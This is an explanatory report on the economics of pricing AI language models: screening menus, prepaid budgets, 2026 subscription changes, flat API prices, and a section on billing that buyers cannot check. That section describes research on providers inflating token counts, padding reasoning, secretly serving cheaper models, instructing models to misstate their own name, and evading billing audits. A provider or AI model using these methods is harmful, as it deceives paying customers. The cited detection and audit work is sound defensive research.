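| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.25 |

The seller turns away every buyer below 0.5, which is half of them, and gives everyone else except the buyer at 1 less than the efficient quality. The buyer at 1 could take the middle plan, which is meant for the buyer at 0.75. That plan is worth 0.5 to the buyer at 1 and costs 0.3125, for a gain of 0.1875, compared with 0.25 from the top plan. If the seller improved the middle plan, it would have to cut the price of the top one.

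Heavy users pay more in total but much less relative to the cost of serving them. The ratio of payment to cost falls from 5.5 for a light user to 1.5 for the heaviest. Of the value that efficient pricing would create, the seller takes half, buyers keep a quarter, and a quarter is lost because the seller serves some buyers too little and others not at all.

### Selling the menu as prepaid budgets

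The seller wants each buyer to reach the chosen quality with the mix of tokens that costs least to supply. It can leave the choice of mix to the buyer if token prices inside the plan equal marginal costs, because the cheapest mix for the buyer is then also the cheapest for the seller. If the seller took its profit on output tokens alone, buyers would ask for shorter answers and send longer prompts than the costs justify. The seller avoids this by taking its profit on the price of the budget.

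If one unit is $100, the buyer at 0.75 pays $31.25 for a wallet holding $12.50, and the buyer at 1 pays $75 for a wallet holding $50. No firm would advertise a wallet that holds less than its price, but the seller can multiply every token price by four and describe the wallets as worth $50 and $200. This doesn't change the mix buyers choose, which depends only on relative prices inside the plan. The same plans now look like discounts of 37.5% and 62.5%.

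A menu of two-part tariffs gives the same result. Each tariff has a fixed fee and a token price equal to marginal cost times θ/h(θ). The buyer with θ = 0.75 pays a fee of $12.50 and 1.5 times marginal cost for tokens, for the same total of $31.25. The buyer with θ = 1 pays a fee of $25 and gets tokens at marginal cost.

### What changed after the first version

The first version of Bergemann, Bonatti and Smolin's *The Economics of Large Language Models* (2025) presented two-part tariffs as its main result. Its abstract described "higher markups for more intensive users", but its Proposition 7 implies the opposite. The proposition sets the markup factor at θ/h(θ), which falls as θ rises under a common condition on the distribution of buyers' values. In the worked example, the factor falls from 1.5 to 1. The abstract's claim holds in that example only if "markup" means the seller's total profit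 on a customer, which rises from $18.75 to $25.

The 2026 abstract drops the claim. *How should AI be priced?* (2026), an article published by the Toulouse School of Economics, where Smolin works, about the new version, explains that heavy users pay more in total but may pay less per token on average. This is consistent with the mathematics of both versions.

The new version is also more general. The first assumed the Cobb-Douglas formula, in which 1% more input tokens always raises quality by the same percentage. The new one assumes only a homogeneous technology, in which multiplying every kind of token by the same factor multiplies quality by a fixed power of that factor. It adds sellers with several models and competition from open-weight models, and it centres the theory on the prepaid budget, with tokens priced at marginal cost.

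### When one number is not enough

The index θ exists only if returns diminish at the same rate on every task. Suppose two customers both have a θ of 1, but one drafts emails, with σ at 0.25, and the other runs coding agents, with σ at 0.75. With a sixteenth of a unit of tokens, the email writer gets a value of 0.5 and the programmer gets 0.125. With 16 units, the email writer gets 2 and the programmer gets 8. The email writer values small plans more and the programmer values large ones more, so no single number can rank the two customers.

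Returns to extra tokens probably often differ across tasks. A longer email reply soon stops being useful, while an agent that runs out of tokens halfway through a repair may produce nothing of value. For such an agent, returns rise at first and then level off, which also breaks the model's assumption of diminishing returns. The 2025 version mentions returns that vary across tasks as a possible extension.

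Even with equal returns, a menu of budgets is the best possible menu only if a buyer's θ is unrelated to which tasks the buyer cares about most, as Bergemann and colleagues assume in their slides. If heavy users are mostly programmers, the seller may earn more by pricing coding separately. The loss from selling plain budgets may be modest, though. In one example from 2025, where buyers differ in how many tasks they have and how much each task is worth, the seller earns about 10% less profit when it cannot control how buyers divide tokens among their tasks.

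The theory also assumes that buyers know what better answers are worth to them before they choose a plan. A firm trying its first coding agent does not know this, and it may not know how many tokens a typical job needs. It has good reason to start with a small or free plan to find out. In the worked menu, the seller offers nothing to people with a low θ, but Anthropic and OpenAI both offer a basic service for free. Free plans make more sense if buyers learn the value of a model by using it. The theory also assumes that both sides can verify token counts, but buyers cannot do this when the reasoning is hidden.

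In companies, the person who uses the model often does not pay for it. The research firm SemiAnalysis talked with more than 50 business customers and found that employers now commonly set token budgets for staff, from $250 to tens of thousands of dollars a month. Some employees exploited their Microsoft 365 Copilot subscriptions to stretch their allowance. Employees might also spend tokens on tasks the company values little, so the budget may be worth less to the company than its θ implies.

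### Buyers who pay for speed

Two answers with the same number of tokens can be worth different amounts if one arrives in two seconds and the other in a minute. McDougall and Sankaralingam (2026), in *Pricing Time, Not Just Tokens*, added speed to the single-seller model. Their buyers have three hidden traits: the value they place on a task (w), their number of tasks, and their time preference (γ). The value of one task is:

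w × x^α × y^β × (L_max − L)^γ

Here x and y are the numbers of input and output tokens, L is the time the answer takes, and L_max is the longest wait the buyer will accept. Delay hurts buyers with a high γ most.

Speed is expensive because hosts save money by processing requests in large batches, which spread the cost of the chips over more requests but slow each one down. McDougall and Sankaralingam estimated this trade-off for Llama3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, on two generations of Nvidia chips. Eight of the older H100 chips rent for $18.32 an hour, and eight of the faster B200 chips for $30.32.

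Their main theorem shows that a seller can sort buyers by impatience without asking about it, provided the faster chips improve the service more for impatient buyers than for patient ones. The seller can then set prices at which impatient buyers choose the fast tier and patient buyers choose the slow one. Within each tier, the seller sets quality by the same rule as before, where the virtual value equals marginal cost. The condition on chips held in 87 of the 105 combinations of settings they tested, and 15 of the 18 failures were among buyers who placed the lowest value on answers.

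The estimated gain in profit from offering two tiers depends heavily on how long buyers will wait and how much they value answers. For one set of buyers, two tiers earned between 26% and 66% more than the best single tier when the longest acceptable wait was 30 to 100 seconds, but 19.9% less when it was ten seconds. A seller that can offer two tiers can always offer only one, so an optimal menu would never earn less than the best single tier. The shortfall means that the paper's rule for dividing buyers between the tiers can pick a bad division. When buyers valued answers ten times as much, two tiers earned less than one at most time limits and never more than 1.5% more. Speed tiers therefore seem to raise profit mainly when the cost of chips is a large part of what a request is worth.

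Sellers offer speed menus, such as Anthropic's separate rates for fast and batch work. According to *'A new renaissance of creativity'* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI launched a $500 monthly ChatGPT plan with its fastest speed tier in September 2026. These menus fit the theory, but any seller's wish to charge more for a better product would also explain them.

### Subscriptions in 2026

TSE points to Anthropic's subscriptions as a good match for the theory, since they differ mainly in how much computing the buyer can use. Anthropic charges $20 a month for Pro, according to Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude plan*. In October 2026 it renamed the larger plans, which EconoTimes' *Claude Drops Five-Hour Cap for Verified Ultra Subscribers* (2026) reports at unchanged prices. Max 5x became Max and Max 20x became Ultra. Taking the old names as multiples of Pro's allowance gives these prices:

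| Plan | Monthly price | Allowance (Pro = 1) | Price per Pro-sized allowance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro | $20 | 1 | $20 |
| Max | $100 | 5 | $20 |
| Ultra | $200 | 20 | $10 |

Under the theory, the price per unit should fall at each step. Here it falls only between Max and Ultra.

OpenAI's changes in the autumn of 2026 look more like screening. When it announced the $500 plan, it also said it would halve the usage included in the $200 plan from 30 October. A seller that follows the theory shrinks its middle plans so that heavy users move up to a larger one. But subscribers objected, and on 30 October OpenAI doubled the limits on its $100, $200 and $500 plans (McNeal, 2026, *OpenAI caves to backlash and reverses course on reducing ChatGPT usage limits*). A seller with no rivals could have ignored the complaints.

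Competition seems to have affected Anthropic's subscriptions too. Megalaa, Kan and Patel (2026), in *Anthropic Subscriptions Offer 5x+ More Value Than OpenAI*, argue that OpenAI's generous resets of usage limits helped it win users for its coding tool, Codex, and that this forced Anthropic to abandon several intended cuts to its own plans.

The largest conflict with the theory is that some subscribers cost far more to serve than they pay, whereas every plan in the worked menu is priced above the cost of its tokens. Tom's Guide's *'The math doesn't work'* describes how SemiAnalysis bought every paid plan from OpenAI and Anthropic in June 2026 and ran long coding tasks until it reached the weekly limits. TechSpot reports that full use of a $200 plan would have cost up to $14,000 at OpenAI's API prices and roughly $8,000 at Anthropic's.

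API prices include a markup, so these figures overstate the seller's cost. SemiAnalysis assumed a gross margin of 75% on API sales, according to posts that PulseAugur collected. On that assumption, the tokens in a fully used plan cost OpenAI up to $3,500 and Anthropic about $2,000. The $200 fee would cover that cost only if the average subscriber used less than about 6% of the allowance at OpenAI, or 10% at Anthropic.

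Sellers can therefore profit from subscriptions only if most people leave most of their allowance unused. In Bergemann and colleagues' model, buyers use their whole allowance because every extra token is worth something to them and they choose the right budget in advance. Real subscribers pay partly for the freedom not to count tokens. Megalaa and colleagues add that sellers also subsidise plans to bring in customers. They estimate that subscriptions provide 10% of Anthropic's revenue but can take more than 40% of the computing it uses to serve models.

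The theory also assumes that the seller commits to a menu that buyers understand, but subscribers don't know how large their budgets are. Both firms show a meter that runs from 0 to 100% over a five-hour or seven-day window, and they can change how fast each model uses it up without telling anyone. In June, SemiAnalysis found more API value in OpenAI's $200 plan, but by October it found over five times more in Anthropic's subscriptions.

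Measurements by Megalaa and colleagues also help test whether tokens inside a plan are priced at marginal cost. They found that the relative rates at which different models and kinds of token use up a plan can differ dramatically from their relative API prices. The two sets of rates would match if both were proportional to cost, so at least one must depart from cost, though the comparison cannot show which.

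### Prepaid credit and business contracts

Coding tools come closer to the theory's prepaid wallet. TSE's examples are Quora's Poe and GitHub Copilot, which resell other firms' models and give subscribers a monthly budget to spend across them. In March 2026 Copilot also let users go over their allowance at a fixed price per request.

Users don't always like such plans. TokenPlans' *The allowance wall* (2026), which collects complaints from online forums, found the most talk of cancelling among subscribers whose dollar allowance runs down at API rates. One person on a $200 plan from the coding tool Cursor said that a small task had used about 21% of the month's quota. These are anecdotes from annoyed customers, but the plans they describe do differ from the theory. The optimal wallet charges the buyer for tokens in proportion to their cost, whereas an API price may include a larger markup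 on some models than on others.

Business contracts have moved towards two-part tariffs. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Pricing Shift Puts AI Consumption Risk Back On Customers* describes how Anthropic changed its business plans in May 2026. Customers had paid $40 or $200 per user per month with usage included, and now pay for access plus a separate charge for the tokens they use. Forrester attributes the change to cost rather than screening, because the old plans worked only while most users consumed a small part of what they had paid for, and automated agents consume far more than people do. The change also moves risk to buyers, who can no longer predict their bills. The theory leaves out this risk because it assumes buyers know their needs in advance.

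Committed-spend discounts are harder to check because firms negotiate them in private. The consultancy Addepto puts them at 30% to 40% or more for customers that commit to spending $1 million to $5 million a year. It describes most business contracts in 2026 as hybrids, often with a committed base and metered charges for extra usage. In the worked menu, the heaviest user pays 40% less per unit of cost than the buyer at 0.75. Larger customers get lower prices in both cases, but the similar size of the discounts is a coincidence because the example's numbers are not based on market data.

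### Why API list prices are flat

Developers charge API customers the same list price per token whether they buy a thousand tokens or a billion, but a profit-maximising seller in Bergemann and colleagues' model would offer quantity discounts. TSE suggests the difference arises because flat prices maximise the total value created, and developers currently put adoption and growth ahead of short-term profit. As evidence, it cites the fall of about 90% in the cost of GPT-4-class capability in 16 months.

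Flat prices maximise total value only if they equal marginal cost. In the worked example, a single seller limited to one flat token price would charge twice marginal cost and earn half as much profit as with the menu. A firm could therefore charge a flat price because it wants growth, or because it wants profit but cannot use a menu. The size of the markup would show which reason applies. If SemiAnalysis's assumed margin of 75% is roughly right, API prices are about four times marginal cost, and developers are not giving up much profit on the API. The growth motive then fits the subsidised subscriptions much better than the API, which is the reverse of TSE's account.

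Falling prices do not support the growth explanation either, since Gundlach and colleagues traced most of the decline to efficiency.

Competition is a simpler explanation for the missing menu. Suppose a rival has the same costs and an equally good model. The plan for the buyer at 0.75 sells for 0.3125 and costs 0.125 to supply, so the rival can offer it for 0.30 and take the customer. Undercutting stops only when every budget sells for what it costs to supply, which is the same as a flat token price at marginal cost.

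But this argument also predicts prices close to cost, which is a problem if margins are high. Rivals whose models differ can keep some markup. In settings like the one Rochet and Stole studied, they may sell tokens at cost and charge a fixed fee. API buyers pay no such fee, perhaps because many of them use models from more than one provider and would have to pay each one. The best evidence for competition comes from subscriptions, where OpenAI and Anthropic visibly reacted to each other.

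Resale may also keep the API price per token the same at every volume. An aggregator such as OpenRouter buys tokens for many small customers, so it could get the heavy-user price and pass on the savings. Quantity discounts on a public price list would therefore not last long. A subscription tied to one person's account is harder to resell.

A single seller could choose flat prices even without rivals or a plan for growth. McDougall and Sankaralingam found that the best price per task does not depend on how many tasks a buyer has, because serving a thousand similar tasks costs a thousand times as much as serving one. They present this as a theoretical basis for flat API prices, but it explains only part of them. In their model, a buyer who uses more tokens on each task pays less per unit of cost, while API prices per token stay the same however many tokens each task uses.

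The most profitable menu also depends on how buyers' values are distributed. If the values follow a power law, with a few many times larger than the rest, then (1 − F)/f grows in proportion to θ. The markup factor θ/h(θ) is then the same for every buyer, and the most profitable menu has a single fee and a single token price. If values are spread evenly, as in the worked example, the markup falls steadily as θ rises.

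Large customers, however, do not pay flat prices. Forrester reports that API discounts of 10% to 15% were typical under Anthropic's old business plans, and Addepto's figures are higher. In 2025 Bergemann and colleagues already expected private deals to include discounts for scale. Flat pricing is therefore mostly limited to the public price list, which applies to buyers too small to negotiate.

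## Charging for work the buyer cannot check

A buyer who pays by the token has to trust the seller about how many tokens the model generated, how many the task needed, and which model produced the answer. The seller decides or records all of this, and the buyer sees only the answer and the bill. Economists call this moral hazard, where one party takes actions that affect another who cannot observe them.

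Hidden reasoning tokens add to the work that buyers cannot check. *CoIn* (2025), which proposes a way to check their number, reports that they often outnumber answer tokens by ten to one or more.

### Misreported token counts

A seller can overstate the token count even when the buyer sees the whole text, because the same text can be split into tokens in several ways. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that writes "Damascus" as two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus". The seller could report "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus" and charge for four. Its cost depends on the tokens the model generated and its revenue on the tokens it reports, so every extra reported token is profit. Competition can make this worse. A seller that charges half an honest rival's price per token but reports twice as many tokens earns the same per answer and attracts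 buyers who compare list prices.

Publishing the probability of each token would make cheating harder. Many models use top-p sampling, which at each step allows only the smallest set of likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, such as 95%. If the seller reports a token outside that set, the buyer can prove the report false. Artola Velasco and colleagues show that finding the way to split a text into the most tokens that still passes this check is NP-hard, so no known method solves it quickly in every case.

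However, a dishonest seller can overcharge without finding the longest split. The researchers wrote a simple algorithm that finds the token in the output with the highest vocabulary number, which is usually a long one, and splits it in two. It repeats this a set number of times, then checks whether the model could have produced the result. If so, the seller reports the longer version. Otherwise, it reports the true one.

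They tested the algorithm on 600 prompts from a public chatbot site. With Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a very small model from Meta, the seller could overcharge by up to 11.2% when p was 0.99, 1.8% when it was 0.95 and 0.28% when it was 0.90. At 0.99, the loosest setting, the seller's profit rose by more than 10.5% even after paying for the plausibility check. The gains appeared when the model's temperature, which controls how random its choices are, was above 1.0, as in creative writing. The experiment shows that the fraud can be profitable, but not that any seller commits it. Sellers that publish no token probabilities would not need the algorithm.

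Artola Velasco and colleagues conclude that sellers should charge by the character. If two ways of splitting the same text into tokens had different prices, the seller would report the more expensive one, so an incentive-compatible price must be the same for every split. Since one possible split is into single characters, the price of any text must equal the sum of the prices of its characters. If all characters have the same price, only the length of the text matters, so "Damascus" is charged as eight characters however the seller splits it.

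A seller that switches to charging by the character can keep its average margin by multiplying its token price by the average number of tokens per character. At four characters per token, for example, $40 per million tokens becomes $10 per million characters. The margin would vary between answers, because text with fewer characters per token costs more to generate for the same revenue. Buyers still could not check charges for reasoning they cannot read, because they cannot count its characters, and sellers would still earn more from longer answers.

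There is some evidence of unexplained token counts in deployed services, though it concerns resellers and input tokens. In *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 20 relays, which are resellers that pass requests on to a developer's model. Five reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the developer's own API did for identical requests. At the earlier worked bill's input rate of $8 per million tokens, that would add 3 to 48 cents to each request.

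Six of the relays let the researchers read their account balance, and all six charged exactly the listed price for the tokens they reported. One of the six reported extra tokens, so checking its bill against the price list would not have revealed the problem. The relay may have added its own instructions to each request, in which case the tokens were real but the buyer had not asked for them, or it may have reported a higher number than it used. The researchers could not tell which.

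### More reasoning than the task needs

A seller can also report its token count accurately but generate more tokens than necessary. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) uses the term "token inflation" for adding hidden tokens to raise the bill without necessarily improving the answer. This padding is hard to distinguish from useful reasoning, because longer reasoning often improves answers slightly.

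Suppose a correct answer is worth $2 to the buyer, reasoning tokens sell for $40 per million and cost the seller $10 per million, and the seller chooses how long the model reasons. The example leaves out charges for input and the visible answer.

| | No reasoning | 5,000 tokens | 20,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of answers correct | 60% | 80% | 82% |
| Seller's cost | $0.00 | $0.05 | $0.20 |
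| Seller's profit, metered billing | $0.00 | $0.15 | $0.60 |
| Seller's profit, fixed price of $0.20 | $0.20 | $0.15 | $0.00 |
| Average value of the answer minus cost | $1.20 | $1.55 | $1.44 |

Under metered billing, the seller earns four times as much from 20,000 tokens as from 5,000, and the buyer pays 60 cents more for an improvement worth 4 cents. Under a fixed price, every token only adds to the seller's costs, so the seller has no reason to generate the extra 15,000 or even the first 5,000, which are worth far more than they cost. In this example, the fixed price wastes more value than metering does.

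Feng and Stiller (2026), in *Who Pays for Thinking?*, studied this trade-off with measured costs. Their application generates either one or eight candidate programs for a task and returns the first that passes some tests, so the buyer may pay for candidates it never sees. They ran it on 106 programming tasks from the LiveCodeBench benchmark with five model deployments, three of which had usable published prices. With one task per call, moving from one candidate to eight multiplied the metered bill by 7.7 to 8.7 but the cost by only 1.3 to 2.0, because the computer processes the candidates together.

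Feng and Stiller then calculated how many candidates a profit-seeking supplier would choose. They set the fixed price halfway between the average metered bills for one and eight candidates and assumed that the model firm and the cloud provider split revenue equally. For Alibaba's Qwen3.8, with and without extended reasoning, the supplier chose eight candidates under metered billing and one under the fixed price, except for a tie in one run. For an older Qwen model, neither pricing rule covered the costs.

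Whether the extra work was worthwhile depends on the buyer. For Qwen3.8 without extended reasoning, eight candidates produced 19 more correct answers and eight more wrong ones across the 106 tasks. If a wrong answer costs the buyer $1 and waiting costs nothing, their formula implies that metered billing is better for society when a correct answer is worth more than about 52 cents, and that the fixed price is better when it is worth between 38 and 52 cents.

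The contract between the model firm and the cloud provider matters too. When the firm paid the cloud provider a flat fee instead of a share of revenue, metered billing led to no service. Eight candidates would have earned the two firms a combined $61.40 per thousand requests, but the cloud provider would have lost $8.30 and so would have refused. These predictions come from measured costs and assumed contracts, not from observing sellers.

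Sellers usually let buyers choose the amount of reasoning, which should limit padding. Gundogan, Turkmen and Bastopcu (2026), in *Keep, Customize, or Exit*, model this as a game in which the seller moves first by setting a price per token and a default reasoning length. The buyer then keeps the default, picks another length or leaves. Accuracy rises with reasoning length r but levels off:

accuracy = D + A(1 − e^(−br))

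D is the accuracy without reasoning, A is the most that reasoning can add to it, and b sets how quickly the gain levels off. A buyer who can freely choose the number of reasoning tokens stops when the value of one more token equals its price plus the value of the time spent waiting for it.

The default length has no effect if the buyer can change it without effort, because the buyer accepts only the length it would have chosen anyway. If changing it takes effort, a seller that profits from each extra token sets the longest default the buyer will tolerate.

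The researchers fitted the accuracy curve to two small reasoning models on five benchmarks and assumed values for the other quantities. For one of the models, Qwen3-8B, on the 2025 AIME mathematics competition, their formulas predict that a buyer would choose about 1,800 reasoning tokens but accept a default of about 4,200. On two of the other benchmarks, the buyer would choose no extra reasoning at the seller's price, so all the reasoning came from the default. The size of the effect depends on the assumed value of convenience, which nobody has measured for buyers of language models.

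A seller can also lengthen the visible answer. In *The More It Says, the More You Pay*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested five ways of doing this on four open-weight models. Some were as simple as a hidden instruction to explain more. All five made answers at least ten times longer on average, while accuracy fell by less than two percentage points.

Their test relies on the diminishing effects of such padding. The auditor sends each question twice, once as it is and once with an instruction that makes answers longer. The instruction makes an honest seller's answer much longer but adds little if the seller is already stretching its answers. With 20 questions, the test caught 85.1% of manipulation, averaged over sellers that tampered with anything from none to all of their requests. It wrongly flagged under 2% of honest services on average.

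Chen and colleagues then tested 15 deployed services that offered OpenAI's GPT models, and the audit flagged seven. They do not treat this as proof that any seller pads its answers deliberately, because they could not see how the services worked. The audit flagged none of the four services selling the older GPT-4o mini, but seven of the other eleven. The researchers had calibrated the test on small open-weight models, so the flags may instead reflect newer GPT models responding less to an instruction to write more.

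### A cheaper model than the one sold

A seller that promises an expensive model can answer some or all requests with a cheaper one and keep the difference. It can also serve a quantised version of the promised model, which needs less computing. How easily a buyer can detect this depends on how similar the two models are.

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested the main methods of detecting when a provider has substituted a different model. Earlier researchers had trained classifiers that identified which model wrote a text about 98% of the time, or around 80% when the choice was between a larger and a smaller model of the same family. When Cai and colleagues used such classifiers to tell a model from its quantised version, accuracy was about 50%, the same as guessing. Benchmarks did little better, with Llama-3-70B scoring 78.2% on a general knowledge test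 and its quantised version 77.8%. Asking a model its name is also unreliable, because the provider can use a hidden instruction to make it give a different one.

A dishonest seller can make detection even harder by substituting another model for only some answers. When Cai and colleagues replaced only 20% of answers with those of a quantised model, a statistical comparison of the texts did no better than chance at detecting the substitution. A seller could also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the advertised model.

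Wu and colleagues measured how the chance of detecting a substituted model depends on which model is used. They chose 25 questions that GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5 answers correctly and cheaper models often get wrong. In a simulation, they mixed real answers with a cheaper model's and recorded how often their test detected the substitution.

| Model sold | Substitute | Detected when 25% of answers replaced | Detected when 50% replaced |
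|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Luna | 54.2% | 99.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Luna | 4.0% | 77.7% |

The hardest substitute to detect is a cheaper model from the same developer and generation, which is also a natural choice for a dishonest provider. Real detection rates are probably lower than these, because the researchers chose the questions using answers from the same substitutes.

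Audits have found many deployed services that don't match the model they advertise. In the summer of 2024, Gao, Liang and Guestrin compared 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models with the weights Meta had released, and 11 gave a different distribution of answers (*Model Equality Testing*, 2024). *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) tested 24 endpoints from unofficial resellers, which it calls shadow APIs. Eleven failed a test that identifies models by their characteristic answers, and some advertised as GPT-5 looked more like the Chinese models GLM-4 or DeepSeek-V3.

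In Wu and colleagues' sample, the test flagged seven of the ten relays that charged less than the developer and two of the ten that charged the same or more. This difference could be due to chance (p = 0.07), and the sample was not random. The worst relay answered 41% of the questions correctly with a model it sold as Claude Opus 5, while Anthropic's own API answered all of them correctly. When the researchers repeated the test 11 to 18 days later, seven of 35 combinations of relay and model gained or lost a flag.

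A mismatch does not prove fraud, because hosts can compress a model, change its settings or run different software for ordinary reasons. Cai and colleagues sent 100 identical prompts to several hosts and to their own copies of two models, with randomness switched off, and the outputs never matched exactly. Newer audits try to allow for this. *API-TAIL* (2026) requires that a test wrongly flag each honest endpoint no more than 10% of the time, whatever its configuration. The audit in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) estimated that 4% of answers had been replaced when a seller had only changed the temperature slightly, and 53% when it had swapped the model. Gao and colleagues' 11 endpoints are best read as serving something other than Meta's exact release, perhaps openly, but a GPT-5 endpoint that resembles GLM-4 is much harder to excuse.

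### Audits and proofs of computation

Of the available remedies, auditing requires the least from the seller. To check resellers, *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (2026) recounts the tokens locally, multiplies the count by the published prices and compares the total with the bill. This method works only for visible text.

*Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a statistical test for overcharging through splits like the one of "Damascus". The auditor estimates how many tokens the model would normally use for each text and subtracts this from the reported number to get the excess, E. The auditor also keeps a score that starts at 1 and multiplies it by 1 + λE after every answer, where λ is a small weight. An honest seller's score has no tendency to grow and has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. If λ is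 0.1 and a seller adds two tokens to every answer, the score rises by 20% each time and passes 20 after 17 answers.

To check a bill for hidden reasoning tokens, a buyer needs either the seller's help or an estimate. In CoIn, the seller commits to a coded fingerprint of every hidden token. The buyer can ask to see a few of these fingerprints to confirm the count, and a second check tests whether the hidden text is relevant to the question. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) instead estimates how long the reasoning should have been and compares this with the bill.

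Sellers can get around all of these methods. According to *Token Inflation* (2026), a seller that reused or made up plausible reasoning could inflate its count by an average of 1,469% without CoIn detecting it. A seller could also manipulate an auditor that predicts reasoning length, for example by rewriting answers. A seller that overstated some counts and understated others achieved net inflation of 50.85% against a running-score auditor, even though the auditor could read all the reasoning. Such audits would still catch careless sellers, but passing one is weak evidence that a determined seller reports honest counts.

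Secure hardware offers stronger evidence. Some Nvidia chips can run a model in a sealed area and certify which program and weights they used. Cai and colleagues found that, with a small Llama model, this reduced throughput by about 3% when the server handled 64 requests at once and by 15% when it handled one. The first token took 9% to 16% longer to arrive. The slowdown is therefore modest for a busy host, but the seller has to adopt the system and let outsiders verify its software, and the buyer has to trust the chip maker. A certificate also cannot show that 20,000 tokens of reasoning were necessary.

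*Where Did My Tokens Go?* (2026) proposes a system of signed records. The buyer signs an authorisation for each request, every firm that handles the request logs its model calls and charges, and a shared ledger stores proof of the final bill. An auditor can then check whether the recorded calls justify the total. Every firm in the chain would have to take part, but resellers that profit from vague bills have little reason to do so.

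### Payment by result

A buyer who can judge the answer may not need to check the work. Suppose the buyer in the worked example pays 40 cents for each correct answer and nothing for a wrong one. The seller then earns an average of 24 cents without reasoning, 27 cents with 5,000 tokens and about 13 cents with 20,000. It therefore chooses 5,000 tokens, the most valuable option, even though the buyer never sees the token count.

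The payment per correct answer must be large enough to make reasoning worthwhile for the seller. Using 5,000 reasoning tokens instead of none costs the seller 5 cents and raises the chance of being paid by 20 percentage points, so the buyer must offer at least 25 cents per correct answer (0.05 divided by 0.20). If reasoning raised accuracy by only 10 points, the minimum would be 50 cents. The same calculation applies to a seller choosing between a good model and a cheap one.

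Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen (2024), in *Incentivizing Quality Text Generation via Statistical Contracts*, extend this to any number of models and quality scores. The buyer announces a payment for each score, and the seller picks the model that maximises its expected payment minus its cost. The buyer does not know the seller's costs but knows an upper limit, b, on how much more the best model costs than any other. The cheapest contract that always makes the best model worthwhile, measured by its largest possible payment, has a maximum payment of:

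b / (1 − R)

R measures how hard it is to tell the models apart from their scores. It adds the two error rates of the best statistical test, which are the share of a cheap model's answers that the test accepts and the share of the best model's answers that it rejects. In the worked example, a test that accepts correct answers and rejects wrong ones accepts 60% of the answers without reasoning and rejects 20% of those with 5,000 tokens, so R is 0.8 and the formula gives 25 cents again.

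Saig and colleagues calculated such contracts from the benchmark results of Meta's Llama 2 and CodeLlama models, which come in three sizes. For code that either passes its tests or fails, a buyer who didn't know the seller's exact costs had to pay about 15% more. Payments were higher for the easier of two sets of programming problems, because the large and small models performed more alike on it.

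For chat answers that GPT-4 graded from 1 to 10, one of the best contracts paid nothing for the lowest score, a bonus for the highest and a standard amount for the rest. When the aim was to minimize the average payment, not knowing the costs raised it by 15%. When the aim was to limit the largest payment, the paper reports an increase of 1.7%, but its figures, a rise from 6.16 to 6.63, imply almost 8%.

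These contracts need a reliable grader. A legal memo is harder to score than a program, which either passes its tests or does not, and a buyer who grades the work gains by marking good work as bad. Grading also costs money, and a grading error can leave a seller unpaid after it has used the expensive model. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (2026) suggests that the buyer first check a cheap signal, such as the length of the answer, and pay for a careful evaluation only when it seems worthwhile. *Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (2026) extends payment by result to open-ended use, including subscriptions, by linking payments to a running measure of the evidence that the seller used the promised model.

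In the contract models the buyer sets the terms, but Artola Velasco and colleagues point out that in the actual market the seller does. A seller that profits from metering has little reason to offer a different deal.

### What reputation and switching can restrain

A buyer with many similar tasks can run a sample through two sellers and compare the cost per correct answer. Provided the rival is not cheating as well, this reveals overcharging from inflated token counts, padding or the substitution of a cheaper model, even if the buyer does not know the cause. The test works best for large overcharges, because reasoning length varies so much between runs of the same question that an overcharge of a few per cent would be undetectable without a very large sample.

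Reputation seems to do little to keep unofficial resellers honest. Chen and colleagues cite a study that traced 17 shadow APIs to 187 academic papers, whose authors had good reason to care which model they were using. They also cite audits of commercial gateways that found bills off by up to 62.8%.

Large developers probably have more to lose, since they sell to the same companies month after month. But the deployed services in the audits described here were third-party hosts and resellers, and Wu and colleagues used the developers' own APIs as the honest reference. The audits therefore cannot show whether OpenAI or Anthropic counts hidden reasoning tokens correctly.

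In Gundogan and colleagues' model, more reasoning makes answers more accurate, and accurate answers keep customers. The seller's concern for its reputation therefore encourages long reasoning, as metered revenue does, while delay and the cost of generating the extra tokens discourage it.

Competition does not reliably fix this either. *Test-Time Compute Games* (2026) models a market in which sellers choose how much computing to spend on an answer, and finds that the outcome can fall short of the social optimum however many sellers there are. The paper proposes an auction in which sellers bid a price and a quality, and the runner-up's offer helps set what the winner receives. In simulations with open-weight models, the auction raised the total benefit to buyers and sellers by 25% when models generated several answers and kept the best, but by only 4% for reasoning models. Buyers would need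 to know the quality of each offer before choosing, the information sellers in this market can most easily misstate.

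## How buyers respond to prices and new models

Buyers who suspect a bad deal can use less or switch to another seller, and if they do neither, the seller faces little pressure. Economists study how much buyers cut back by estimating price elasticities, and they study switching by tracking what happens to older models when a new one launches. Their elasticity estimates for language models range from almost zero to slightly above one, mostly because the researchers compare different things.

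### Comparing different models

Researchers usually estimate an elasticity by fitting a line to the logarithms of price and quantity and taking its slope. This works if the products differ only in price, but language models also differ in quality.

In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) plotted use against price for the models on OpenRouter between November 2024 and November 2025. Most of them work at OpenRouter, and two work at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. They measured price as what buyers paid per token, averaged over input and output, after cache discounts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost $1.96 per million tokens and Qwen 2 7B Instruct, a small open-weight model, cost $0.05, yet buyers used about 9,000 times as many tokens of Claude. Comparing only these two models would suggest that buyers prefer to pay more.

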